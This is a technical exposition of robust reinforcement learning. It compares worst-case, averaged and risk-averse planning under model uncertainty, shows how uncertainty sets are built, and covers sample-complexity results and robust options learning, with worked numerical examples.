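Some deterministic policy is always optimal under the probabilistic criterion, but the agent may have to randomise under the noisy one. Suppose that pushes range from $-1$ to $1$, that $\alpha=\tfrac12$, and that the reward is the size of the executed push in either direction. If the agent always pushes with $+1$, the opponent can cancel it by pushing with $-1$. If the agent instead tosses a coin between $+1$ and $-1$, the opponent has to choose its push without knowing the result, and the average reward is $\tfrac12$ whatever the opponent chooses.

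### Three states and one unknown

Grand-Clément's small example with a good and a bad state shows how much the timing of a disturbance matters. As before, action 1 leads from the start state $s_0$ to the good state with probability $p$, and action 2 does so with probability $1-p$. Here $p$ is either 0 or 1, so one action always leads to the good state and the other never does, but the agent does not know which. An agent that knew $p$ would earn 4.74 at $\gamma=0.9$.

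Suppose first that $p$ is unknown but fixed. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at every visit to $s_0$ and guarantees 2.37, while an agent with a memory can toss the coin once and then keep to the action that works. The first try is worth $0.9\times\tfrac12=0.45$ on average, and every later visit succeeds:

$$0.45+\frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^2}=0.45+3.84\approx4.29.$$

No policy can guarantee more, because the agent cannot tell the two actions apart before its first try. This agent loses only 0.45 in total by not knowing $p$.

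Now suppose that a fair coin decides $p$ again at every visit, and that the agent knows this. Either action then works half the time, whatever happened before, so every policy earns 2.37 on average. If the coin decided $p$ only once, at the start, the learning agent would still earn 4.29. In both versions, chance determines $p$ with known odds, and before the first try each action has the same one-in-two chance of working at any later visit. The learning agent earns more in the second version because $p$ stays the same between visits.

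In the last variant, an opponent who knows the policy and the history sets $p$ at each visit, just before the agent draws its action. If the agent picks action 1 with probability $x_t$, the opponent can limit the agent's chance of success to the smaller of $x_t$ and $1-x_t$, which is at most one half. So no policy can guarantee more than 2.37, and choosing between the two actions with a fair coin at every visit achieves this guarantee. An opponent who sets $p$ after seeing the action can make every visit fail.

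The learning policy does badly against either opponent. Its action is predictable after the first visit, so even an opponent who moves before the action limits the policy's total to the 0.45 from the first try.

| Guaranteed or average return at $\gamma=0.9$ | $p$ fixed, unknown | Fair coin at each visit | Opponent moves before the action | Opponent moves after the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick action 1 | 0 | 2.37 | 0 | 0 |
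| Toss a coin at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0 |
| Try once, then keep what works | 4.29 | 2.37 | 0.45 | 0 |

The value of learning also depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. Suppose the bad state is a broken arm, which ends the run. The learning policy then fails permanently half the time and guarantees only 2.37. Tossing a coin at every visit guarantees even less, 0.76, because the agent keeps risking the arm after it could have learned which action is safe.

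The guarantee can also hide the value of learning. If $p$ is fixed but can be anywhere between 0 and 1, learning no longer raises the guarantee, which is 2.37 for both the coin-tosser and the learner. But the learner settles on action 1 with probability $p$ and on action 2 with probability $1-p$, so its later visits succeed with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is at least one half, with equality only at $p=0.5$, so the learner earns more than the coin-tosser at every other $p$. At $p=0.9$ it earns 3.60, compared with 2.37 for the coin-tosser. A planner who looks only at the worst case still has no reason to prefer the learner.

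### The case against a sharp distinction

Robustness to a wrong model, to noise and to attack could be seen as the same problem in different notation. Schott and colleagues write all three with a single formula, in which the agent maximises its return under the worst alteration of the environment. They also class any tampering with actions as a change to the transition law, since the agent's command then has a different effect. Several exact equivalences support this view, though each holds only under certain conditions.

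**Altered actions as altered models.** Tessler and colleagues prove that their probabilistic criterion is a robust MDP. The set of transition laws consists of the mixtures

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_{\bar a}\bar\pi(\bar a\mid s)\,P(\cdot\mid s,\bar a),$$

one for each policy $\bar\pi$ of the opponent, with the rewards mixed in the same way. The set is convex and rectangular. It also saves the designer some work, because a single number $\alpha$ replaces a list of possible masses, lengths and frictions.

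However, this set contains only a narrow range of errors. Suppose that in the three-state example, action 1 always works under the nominal model, and the opponent picks action 1 with probability $y$ when it takes over. Action 1 then succeeds with probability $(1-\alpha)+\alpha y$ and action 2 with probability $\alpha y$. The gap is always $1-\alpha$, so the agent's choice matters less as $\alpha$ grows, but action 1 remains better for any $\alpha$ below 1. The set therefore contains no model in which the controls are reversed. An optimal policy under this criterion always picks action 1, and earns nothing if the true model has $p=0$.

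Every action disturbance of this kind is therefore a wrong transition model, but many wrong transition models are not action disturbances. The theorem does not show whether a longer arm resembles a weak opponent at the motors, because that depends on the arm.

False observations are harder to fit into this scheme. The opponent can only make the agent do what the agent's policy would do in some other state, so the possible harm depends on the policy. In a robust MDP, by contrast, the uncertainty set is the same for every policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend robust MDPs for changes in physical quantities such as mass and length, and their own model for errors in what the agent sees.

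**Rectangular sets as opponents.** Most of the confusion comes from the equivalence between a fixed law from a rectangular set and a law that an opponent re-chooses. Grand-Clément proves that an opponent that sees the current state before choosing can do no more harm to a memoryless policy than the worst fixed law from an enlarged, rectangular version of the set.

Another of his examples shows why. An agent moves between rooms A and B, starting in A. It has no choices to make and earns 1 at each step where it stays in the same room. One law always sends it to A, another always sends it to B, and the set also contains every mixture of the two. If a single law holds throughout and $\gamma=0.9$, the worst one sends the agent to A about 47% of the time, and the return is 4.99. If an opponent can switch laws at every step, it moves the agent to the other room each time, and the return is 0.

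If the law stays fixed but the set is rectangular, the worst case can combine the second law's behaviour in room A with the first law's behaviour in room B. The combined law sends the agent from A to B and from B to A, so the return is 0 again, although the law never changes. Similarly, the factory's impossible arm, which is long when reaching up and short when reaching down, has the same effect on the policy as an arm that changes length while it moves.

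A discounted robust MDP that is rectangular by state-action pair can be rewritten as a game in which the agent and an opponent take turns. One that is convex and rectangular by state can be rewritten as a game in which they move at the same time. According to Grand-Clément, the first paper on robust MDPs, in 1973, already noted the connection. Players in these games see each other's past moves, whereas the agent in a robust MDP sees only the states it reaches, not the transition probabilities. This makes no difference with discounted rewards, because neither side needs memory to play optimally, but it can matter when the objective is the long-run average reward.

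So a designer who writes down a set of possible arms, makes it rectangular and convex, and solves the robust Bellman equation gets a policy that is optimal against an opponent who can re-choose $p$, even if the designer had no opponent in mind. The problem with a fixed $p$ is different, as the table above shows, and the two problems have the same answer only when learning cannot raise the guarantee.

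### Caution about risk, and randomness in the policy

**Risk aversion as robustness.** The driver who had to choose between a fast and a slow road did not trust the estimate that the fast road is clear 90% of the time. A second driver trusts the estimate completely, but worries about bad days. This driver ranks the roads by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst given fraction of cases, and sets the fraction to a quarter. The worst quarter of days on the fast road consists of the 10% when it is blocked, which pay 0, and another 15% when it is clear, which pay 10:

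$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}=\frac{0.10\times0+0.15\times10}{0.25}=6.$$

The first driver, who feared the road might be clear only 60% of the time, also valued it at 6. Both drivers take the slow road, which always gives a reward of 7.

The match is exact because the CVaR for a fraction $\lambda$ equals the worst expected value over all distributions that make no outcome more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely as under the nominal distribution. With $\lambda=0.25$, the probability of a blockage can rise from 0.1 to 0.4. A risk measure is called "coherent" if it has a few natural properties, such as scaling in proportion to the stakes. Grand-Clément gives the general theorem that every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. Osogami worked out the connection for Markov decision processes in 2012.

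An agent can apply CVaR over many steps in two ways, which lead to different uncertainty sets. One is to apply it once, to the total return. The corresponding adversary has a single budget for the whole run: with $\lambda=0.25$, it can make a given sequence of events at most four times as likely. Because using the budget in one state leaves less for the others, the set is not rectangular, and the problem is usually hard to solve.

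The agent can instead apply CVaR again at every step, to the value of what comes next. This gives a rectangular set and an ordinary robust Bellman equation, but it lets the adversary multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to four at each step. Over ten steps, the adversary could make an unlucky sequence up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely, if the sequence was rare enough. The score also no longer depends only on the distribution of total return. Two policies with the same distribution can get different scores because under one of them it becomes clear earlier that the return will be low.

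Risk aversion has a more serious limit as protection against a wrong model. These sets contain no model that allows an event the nominal model rules out, because multiplying a probability of zero by four still gives zero. In a deterministic simulator, each action has one possible next state, so the set contains only the simulator and risk aversion changes nothing. An agent trained with a CVaR objective on a noiseless simulation of the 50 cm arm therefore gets no protection against a 55 cm arm from this equivalence, however small a fraction it uses.

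**Regularisation as robustness.** Many learning algorithms add a bonus for policies that spread their choices over several actions. The usual measure of spread is the entropy $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, with some weight $\tau$. For a single state, the following identity holds:

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)+\tau H(\pi)=\min_{q}\sum_a\pi(a)\big[r(a)-\tau\log q(a)\big],$$

where $q$ ranges over all probability distributions on the actions. The right-hand side is a worst case in which an adversary adds $-\tau\log q(a)$ to the reward of each action. The adversary can make this addition small for one action by raising $q(a)$. Since the $q(a)$ sum to 1, that makes it large for others, so an agent that spreads its choices is hard to hurt. The entropy bonus is thus exactly a form of robustness, but to errors in the reward.

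Schott and colleagues cite a proof by Eysenbach and Levine (2022) that learning with an entropy bonus also solves a class of robust problems in which the dynamics change. Schott and colleagues add that such methods suit mild variations but usually do not prepare an agent for a specific attack or an abrupt change.

The three-state example shows both the protection and its limit. If the nominal model has $p=1$, an agent without the bonus always picks action 1, and earns 4.74 if the model is right and nothing if $p=0$. Suppose the bonus makes it pick action 1 only 80% of the time. It then earns 3.79 if the model is right and 0.95 if $p=0$. The agent gives up some reward when the model is right to earn some when it is wrong, but it still does not detect which action works.

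Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) studied penalties on the policy more generally, and a short calculation shows why errors in the transitions are harder to guard against than errors in the rewards. Suppose the rewards in a state can be off by a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$. The worst case lowers the policy's expected reward there by $\varepsilon\lVert\pi\rVert$, where $\lVert\pi\rVert$ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is smallest when the agent picks all actions equally often. A fixed penalty on the policy therefore fully accounts for the reward errors.

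If instead the transition probabilities out of that state can be off by a total length of at most $\eta$, the loss is

$$\gamma\,\eta\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\pi\rVert .$$

(This ignores the requirement that the altered probabilities remain valid, so it can overstate the harm.) The penalty now depends on the value function $v$, which changes as the agent learns. A wrong transition matters more when the next states differ greatly in value, and a fixed penalty on randomness alone cannot account for that. Adding an entropy bonus to an algorithm protects against some set of models, but the designer did not choose that set and may not know whether it includes the replacement arm.

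### The price of planning for an opponent

There is a sensible reply to all these distinctions, which is to plan for the hardest problem and stop worrying about the others. An opponent who can re-choose the law at every step can also choose the same law every time. Hence, for every policy,

$$\min_{\kappa}R(\pi,\kappa)\;\le\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P),$$

and whatever a policy guarantees against re-chosen dynamics, it also guarantees against a fixed wrong model from the same set. The converse fails. The learning policy guarantees 4.29 when $p$ is fixed and 0.45 when an opponent can change it, so a designer who wrongly assumes that the dynamics are fixed may be badly caught out.

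The reply is correct, but this safety can greatly reduce the guaranteed return. In the three-state example, the coin-tossing policy designed for the opponent guarantees 2.37 when $p$ is fixed, 45% less than the learner. The gap widens as future rewards count for more, because the learner loses reward to its ignorance only once, while the coin-tosser loses reward at every visit. With $\gamma=0.99$, the learner guarantees 49.25 and the coin-tosser 24.87.

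The advantage of memory grows further with more actions. Suppose only one of ten actions works, and it is always the same one. The best memoryless policy picks at random and guarantees 0.47 at $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that tries the actions in random order, never repeats a failure, and stays with the one that works guarantees 2.19, more than four times as much.

Planning for an opponent who also sees the action is even worse. Every policy in the original example then has a guarantee of 0, so the bound is correct but doesn't help the planner choose between them. The planner could always pick action 1 and would earn nothing if $p$ turned out to be 0. A set that is rectangular by state-action pair has the same effect.

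The factory's replacement arm has a fixed length. The agent might learn that length from a few test movements and could then use a policy suited to it. An agent that instead uses a single cautious policy, designed for all lengths or for an arm that changes length as it moves, loses that advantage for as long as the arm is in service.

Designers often accept the loss for computational reasons. Grand-Clément notes that with only two candidate transition models, finding the policy with memory that maximises the lower of its two returns is NP-hard in general. If the opponent can choose the transition model again after seeing the state, some memoryless policy is optimal, and solving the robust Bellman equation finds it. Designers may plan for such an opponent because they can solve that problem, even when the factory's transition model stays the same from one step to the next.

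## Theory: choosing which models to guard against, and the cost

The robust Bellman equation takes the uncertainty set as an input. The guarantee does not apply if the set excludes the true dynamics, but a set that includes every conceivable model makes all policies look about equally bad. To build the set, designers usually list a few simulator settings, estimate a region from data, or draw a ball around the nominal model.

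### A handful of simulator settings

Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, used short lists of models. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, they set the nominal pole length to 0.3 and drew five lengths at random around it. For a pendulum, they drew ten masses around a nominal mass of 2.

Such a list leaves out everything the designer did not vary. If the designer varies only pole length, no model on the list will have a sticky bearing, and a simulator that treats poles as rigid cannot simulate a flexible one. A few random draws can also miss the extremes of the parameter that varies. The chance that none of five randomly drawn lengths falls among the longest 10% is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

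The designer can instead allow a continuous region of parameters around the nominal ones. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) warn in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* that a large region can make the policy over-cautious and a small one can make it risky. They propose making the region wider for parameters that affect the value function more. In their example, a particle must reach a target 4 units away horizontally and 3 vertically, with separate friction in each direction. The horizontal friction matters more, so the region allows it an error of up to 0.8, against 0.6 for the vertical friction. The method guards against larger errors in the parameters that matter most under the nominal model, but it covers only parameters the designer has chosen to include.

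### A region estimated from data

From a log of past transitions, the designer can compute a region that contains the true model with, say, 95% probability. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) point out in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* that such regions are often very large and lead to over-cautious policies.

Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose a policy's return depends linearly on ten parameters with independent, normally distributed errors. A ball that contains all ten true values with 95% probability has a radius of 4.28 standard deviations, so the worst model in it gives a return 4.28 standard deviations below the prediction. But the return has only a 5% chance of falling more than 1.64 standard deviations below the prediction. A designer who covers the parameters to get a 95% guarantee on the return therefore subtracts more than twice as much from the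 prediction as necessary.

More data shrinks the region around the system that produced the data, which can leave other systems outside it. Suppose boxes slip on 10% of lifts with the factory's short arm and on 25% with the long one. If the log records one slip in ten lifts by the short arm, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points, and an interval of two standard errors on either side still includes 25%. With 100 slips in 1,000 lifts, the interval runs from about 8% to 12%, so the factory is no longer protected against the long arm's slip rate.

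Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, proves a bound that separates the two kinds of error. When a robust policy runs under a different distribution from the one that supplied the samples, the bound on its loss has a statistical part, which typically vanishes as the sample grows, and a part that reflects the mismatch between the two distributions and does not vanish. For a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the reason is visible in one line:

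$$D(P_{\text{true}},\hat P)\;\le\;D(P_{\text{true}},P_{\text{nominal}})+D(P_{\text{nominal}},\hat P),$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimate. The number of samples limits the last term. To limit the structural error, $D(P_{\text{true}},P_{\text{nominal}})$, the designer needs some other evidence, such as measurements on the machine that will actually run the policy.

### A ball around the nominal model

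The third kind of set contains every transition law within some distance of the nominal one. Let $p$ be the nominal distribution over next states and $q$ an alternative. The usual distances are

- total variation (TV), $\tfrac12\sum|q-p|$, which is the amount of probability that has to move;
- chi-squared, $\sum (q-p)^2/p$, which penalises increases in rare events heavily;
- KL, $\sum q\log(q/p)$, which also penalises them, but less;
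- Wasserstein, the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves.

The fast road from the driver's example shows how they differ. In each row below, the chance of a blockage rises by 0.3, and $d$ is the distance between the states "clear" and "blocked".

| Chance of a blockage | TV | Chi-squared | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.31 | $0.3\,d$ |
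| From 0.01 to 0.31 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 0.82 | $0.3\,d$ |
| From 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | infinite | infinite | $0.3\,d$ |

KL and chi-squared balls exclude any model that allows a transition the nominal model rules out. A KL ball of any radius around a deterministic simulator therefore contains only that simulator. In *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and Si (2026) write the restriction on transitions into their definition of KL sets and note that TV and Wasserstein sets do not need it.

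TV balls have a different weakness, which is that TV distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the simulator predicts one exact position for the gripper and the real gripper always ends up 1 mm to the left, the two distributions do not overlap and their TV distance is 1, the maximum. A TV ball of radius 0.05 therefore excludes this small error, yet it includes a model in which the box jumps to the far end of the factory on one step in twenty.

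A Wasserstein ball handles the 1 mm error well because the probability moves only 1 mm. It excludes frequent large jumps. With a radius of 1 cm, the box can fall a full metre at most 1% of the time. The designer must also supply a distance between states. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) typically derives its distance from Euclidean distance. For a robot arm, this combines differences in joint angle with differences in joint speed, so the set of models depends on the units used.

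### Worst case, average and CVaR

After choosing the set of models, we must still choose how to score a policy on it. Suppose the set has ten equally likely models. Policy A returns 100 on average under nine of them and 20 under the tenth, while policy B returns 80 under all ten.

The worst-case objective, $\min_i R(\pi,P_i)$, gives A a score of 20. The soft-robust objective is the average over models, $\sum_i\omega_i R(\pi,P_i)$, where $\omega_i$ is the probability of model $i$. For A, it is $0.9\times100+0.1\times20=92$. CVaR averages over the worst given fraction of models. With the fraction set to a fifth, this means one model at 20 and one at 100, so A scores 60. Lobo and colleagues use the general formula

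$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda[Z]=\max_b\Big(b-\frac{\mathbb E[\max\{b-Z,0\}]}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction and $Z$ is here the expected return under a randomly drawn model. For A the maximum is at $b=100$, which gives $100-8/0.2=60$.

| | Worst case | CVaR, worst fifth | Soft-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20 | 60 | 92 |
| Policy B | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Only the soft-robust objective prefers A. (The CVaR here is over models. The cautious driver in the previous section applied it to lucky and unlucky days under a single trusted model.)

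A fourth common score is the percentile criterion, the highest return that the policy reaches with a given probability. At 90%, A scores 100, and would still score 100 if its return under the tenth model were minus a million. Lobo and colleagues criticise the criterion for ignoring this tail and recommend a weighted mix of the mean and CVaR. With equal weights, A scores 76. A has the better mixed score as long as CVaR has less than 37.5% of the weight.

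They call this mix "soft-robust", which here means the plain average. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) uses the same term for a generalised worst-case problem.

### The averaging trap

The return under the average transition law, $\bar P=\sum_i\omega_iP_i$, is generally not the average of the returns under the individual models. Solving the ordinary MDP with transition law $\bar P$ therefore may not optimise the soft-robust objective.

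Suppose a working machine has a fixed chance of jamming at each step, and a jammed machine has a 50% chance of working again at the next. If the chance of jamming is 10%, the machine works for 83% of its steps in the long run. If the chance is 90%, it works for 36%. When the two cases are equally likely, the expected share of working steps is about 60%. A model that uses the average chance of jamming, 50%, predicts only 50%.

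Derman and colleagues define their objective as the average of the returns, but their algorithm updates the policy with $\bar P$, and they state that the two agree. The machine above is a counterexample if one unknown model holds throughout. Their method fits a world that draws a new model at every step, in which case model uncertainty is just noise. (In a problem with only one transition, the two do agree.)

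The more serious loss is that the agent can no longer learn which model it is in. Lobo and colleagues illustrate this with chemotherapy, where a patient's condition reveals something about how that patient responds to the drug. To put numbers on it, suppose half of patients are responders, for whom each cycle works 80% of the time, and for the rest it works 20% of the time. The average law gives every cycle a 50% chance, whatever happened before. But after three failures in a row, the probability that the patient is a responder is

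$$\frac{0.2^3}{0.2^3+0.8^3}\approx1.5\%,$$

and the next cycle has a 21% chance of working. A doctor who plans with the average law would keep treating this patient as if nothing had happened. The same thing happens in the three-state example, where the average law makes the two actions identical and trying one of them teaches the agent nothing.

Planning with an average or estimated law also tends to overestimate a policy's value, because the planner picks the policy with the highest estimate, and a high estimate is partly luck. Lobo and colleagues prove that the true soft-robust objective, with the model held fixed, removes this bias on average if the prior over models is right. In their test on a small problem with five states, three actions and 100 logged transitions, plans based on the raw estimates consistently did worse than forecast. Averaging the laws reduced the bias slightly, and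 keeping the model fixed removed it.

Optimising the correct objective is NP-hard. The best policy may need to remember past states and actions, and the best memoryless policy may have to choose actions at random. In practice, memory does not always help: *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) maximises the same average over fixed models, and its memoryless policies did better than the history-dependent policies that existing algorithms could find.

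### How much data a robust policy needs

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent preparing for many models may need more or less data than one preparing for a single model, depending on how the distance between models is measured.

They assume finitely many states and actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, a set that is rectangular by state-action pair, and a simulator of the nominal model that the learner can query from any state and action. The goal is a policy whose worst-case return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible from every state. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, ordinary learning needs about

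$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

samples, up to constants and logarithms. With a TV ball of radius $\sigma$, Shi and colleagues prove that robust learning needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\epsilon^2},$$

which is never more than the ordinary number. With a chi-squared ball, it can be far more.

Two works from November 2026 give upper bounds that fall to the ordinary rate when the ball is tiny. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) does this for chi-squared balls, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* does it for KL balls. The 2023 upper bound for chi-squared balls did not fall to that rate.

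The table gives the factor by which each distance multiplies the ordinary number of samples. The last column gives this factor at $\gamma=0.9$, ignoring constants and logarithms, for balls just large enough to include a rise in the chance of a blockage from 0.1 to 0.4. Here $p_\wedge$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, which is 0.1 in this example.

| Distance and radius | Factor relative to ordinary learning | Road example |
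|---|---|---|
| TV, $\sigma$ | $(1-\gamma)/\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}$ | 1/3 |
| Chi-squared, $\sigma$ | at least $1+\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, at most $1+\max\{\sqrt\sigma,\sigma\}/(1-\gamma)$ | 11 |
| KL, $\delta$ between $1-\gamma$ and 1 | at least $\max\{1,\ \delta e^{\delta}/(1-\gamma),\ \delta^2(1-\gamma)/p_\wedge\}$, at most $1+\min\{e^{\delta/p_\wedge},\sqrt\delta/p_\wedge\}+\sqrt\delta/(1-\gamma)$ | 4 to 12 |

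Why does a TV ball make learning easier? From any state, the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, so no state can be much better than any other. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and worst robust values, then $\Delta\le1+\gamma(1-\sigma)\Delta$, and hence

$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.3$, the gap is at most 2.7, compared with 10 in an ordinary MDP. Sampling errors do less damage when the next states have similar values, so the agent needs less data. This benefit is smaller than it seems, though, because it comes partly from the agent's choices mattering less. An error of $\epsilon$ is also a larger share of a smaller gap.

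Chi-squared balls instead magnify small sampling errors. Suppose an action causes a crash with probability 0.001. A ball of radius 1 around the true distribution allows crash probabilities of up to 3.3%. If the learner sees no crash, its estimated probability is 0, and the ball around the estimate allows no crashes. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated probability therefore causes an error of 3.3 points in the worst-case probability.

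Once the radius of a KL ball reaches $\log(1/p_\wedge)$, the adversary can pick any next state that has nonzero probability under the nominal model and make it certain. The learner then only has to find out which next states can occur, without estimating their probabilities, so about $SA/p_\wedge$ samples are enough however small $\epsilon$ is.

For tasks without discounting, the score is the long-run average reward per step. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, settle the number of samples for TV balls up to logarithms. They assume that under every memoryless policy and every model in the set, the system ends up in a single group of recurring states. Let $H_0$ be the bias span of the nominal problem, which measures how much total reward the agent can gain by starting in the best state instead of the worst, and let $H_\sigma$ be the same quantity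 for the robust problem. The number is

$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} & \text{if }\epsilon\text{ is above about }\sigma H_0,\\[2pt] \min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2 & \text{if it is below.}\end{cases}$$

In the first case, the learner tolerates a larger error than the adversary can cause, so solving the nominal problem is good enough. In the second, learning a robust policy can be harder than learning an ordinary one. If both spans are 10 and $\sigma=0.3$, the factor is 40, four times the ordinary factor.

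This is compatible with the result that TV robustness is free, because Yang and colleagues allow the radius to be smaller than $\sigma$ for some state-action pairs, while Shi and colleagues use the same radius everywhere. With one common radius, $H_\sigma$ is at most $1/\sigma$ by the argument above. That is 3.3 here, so a robust span of 10 is impossible. The limit no longer holds if a designer trusts the model more in some states than in others, as most would.

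Lu and colleagues cover more distance measures under a weaker assumption. The agent need only be able to travel between all the states that matter under some policy, not under every policy. For KL balls, the radius must also be small enough that every transition that is possible in the nominal model stays possible. Their upper bound on the number of samples their method needs to find a near-optimal policy is about $SA\,H_\sigma^2/(p_\wedge^2\epsilon^2)$. With $p_\wedge=0.01$, $1/p_\wedge^2$ alone is 10,000. For TV balls, this bound is much weaker than the one by Yang and colleagues.

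All of these theorems take the centre and radius of the ball as given, so none shows whether the ball contains the real machine's transition model.

### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

Derman and colleagues illustrate the objection with a career choice. An agent that wants to make money can teach at a school for low but safe pay, or found a startup and either earn a fortune or go bankrupt. If the set of models includes one in which startups nearly always fail, an agent that plans for the worst case will teach, however unlikely that model is. They argue that averaging over the set gives a better balance.

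The main reply is that the average is only as reliable as its weights. Policy A beats policy B on average when the bad model has a probability of one in ten, but B is better once that probability exceeds one in four. At one in three, A averages 73. When the ten models are settings that an engineer typed into a simulator, nobody knows which of these probabilities is right, and the worst-case objective does not use them.

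The choice also depends on how many arms are installed. With policy A, a company that installs hundreds of arms, each drawn independently from the ten models, will average close to 92 per arm. A factory that buys one arm will get either 100 or 20 from the same policy, and if 20 means a wrecked production line, it may reasonably prefer the sure 80.

Some of the caution comes from the set of models rather than the objective. A policy that gives up reward to guard against the impossible arms in a rectangular set gets nothing in return. Softening the objective gives such models less weight but does not remove them. Derman and colleagues describe two lines of work that address this problem directly while keeping the worst-case objective. Mannor, Mebel and Xu keep planning tractable while coupling the errors in different states, so that the adversary cannot choose them all independently. Lim, Xu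 and Mannor let the agent learn during operation which transitions behave like ordinary chance and which look adversarial, so that it is cautious only about the second kind. Their algorithm relies on a finite set of states, so it cannot be applied directly to a robot arm.

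## Theory: how robust options are learned

The planners described so far could choose an action for each state separately. A robot's policy usually has far fewer parameters than the robot has states, so it may be too simple for the task. It can also fail if the dynamics differ from those in training. Mankowitz and colleagues (2018) use options to make up for the simple policy and worst-case training to guard against wrong transitions.

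In the cart-pole task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. A policy that pushes left or right with fixed probabilities, whatever the state, drops the pole even if the simulator is perfect, because the cart must push towards the side on which the pole is falling. An agent with two options, one that mostly pushes left and one that mostly pushes right, can balance the pole if it switches between them at the right moments. Those moments may depend on the pole's length, so options learned with one length may fail with another. Training with several lengths might fix this, but adding more options would not.

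### Dividing the states among options

The 2018 method builds on the option framework in *Adaptive Skills Adaptive Partitions (ASAP)* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2016). ASAP simultaneously learns the skills and the regions where each one applies. It separates the regions with $K$ hyperplanes, flat boundaries that each cut the state space in two. Each state gets a $K$-bit code that records which side of each hyperplane it lies on, and each of the $2^K$ possible codes has its own option.

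The boundaries are soft. Let $\psi(s)$ be a vector of features of the state and $h_k$ the parameters of hyperplane $k$. The probability that bit $k$ equals 1 is

$$q_k(s)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-c\,\psi(s)^\top h_k\big)},$$

where a larger $c$ makes the boundary sharper. The probability $p(i\mid s)$ of option $i$ is the product of the probabilities of its bits. Suppose there are two hyperplanes, and that in some state the bits equal 1 with probabilities 0.88 and 0.27. The agent then picks option 10 with probability $0.88\times0.73=0.64$, option 11 with probability 0.24, option 00 with 0.09 and option 01 with 0.03. Each option has an internal policy $\pi_i$, which picks actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(c\,\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_i)$ for some features $\phi$. The overall policy is the mixture

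$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{2^K}p(i\mid s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

ASAP trains all these parameters by policy gradient, which means that it repeatedly shifts them in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. At each step of a run, the agent draws bits $b_k$, which select option $i$, and then an action $a$. The formulas in the paper simplify to

$$h_k:\;\;c\,\psi(s)\,\big(b_k-q_k(s)\big),\qquad \theta_i:\;\;c\Big(\phi(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_i(a'\mid s)\,\phi(s,a')\Big),$$

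each multiplied by the return of the run. If the agent drew a 1 where $q_k=0.6$ and the run went well, the hyperplane shifts so that a 1 becomes more likely in similar states. The internal policy likewise shifts towards the action it took.

ASAP's definition of a skill includes a termination rule, but the mixture does not use it, and the agent draws an option again at every step. In a region where option 10 has probability 0.64, the agent uses it for five steps in a row only 11% of the time. An option lasts only because the agent stays well inside its region. So mathematically, ASAP produces a single differentiable policy assembled from simple parts.

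The framework can also train on several tasks at once. The features $\psi$ may then include a description of the task, and the objective is the average return over a distribution of tasks. An agent that knew the length of its arm could use this to choose different options for long and short arms. Robust options are for an agent that does not know the length. (The ASAP paper also uses the phrase "misspecified model", but for a poor initial set of skills and regions, which is closer to feature-based misspecification than to a wrong transition model.)

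### Robust Options Policy Iteration

Robust Options Policy Iteration (ROPI) is the 2018 paper's method for training such a policy against the worst case. The designer supplies a nominal model and an uncertainty set, for example a range of plausible values for a physical parameter. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the nominal model and record the states, actions and rewards.
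2. Fit a worst-case value function for the current policy, called the critic, to this data.
3. Move the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the worst-case return.

**The worst-case critic.** The second step uses robust projected value iteration, which Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014) developed in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* for problems with too many states for a table. They approximate the value of a state by a weighted sum of features, $\phi(s)^\top w$. Given weights $w_k$, the algorithm computes a target for every recorded step,

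$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s_t,a_t)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\phi(s')^\top w_k,$$

and finds the new weights by least squares:

$$w_{k+1}=\arg\min_w\sum_t\big(\phi(s_t)^\top w-y_t\big)^2.$$

It repeats this until the weights settle. The nominal model therefore supplies the states, while the uncertainty set determines what might happen next.

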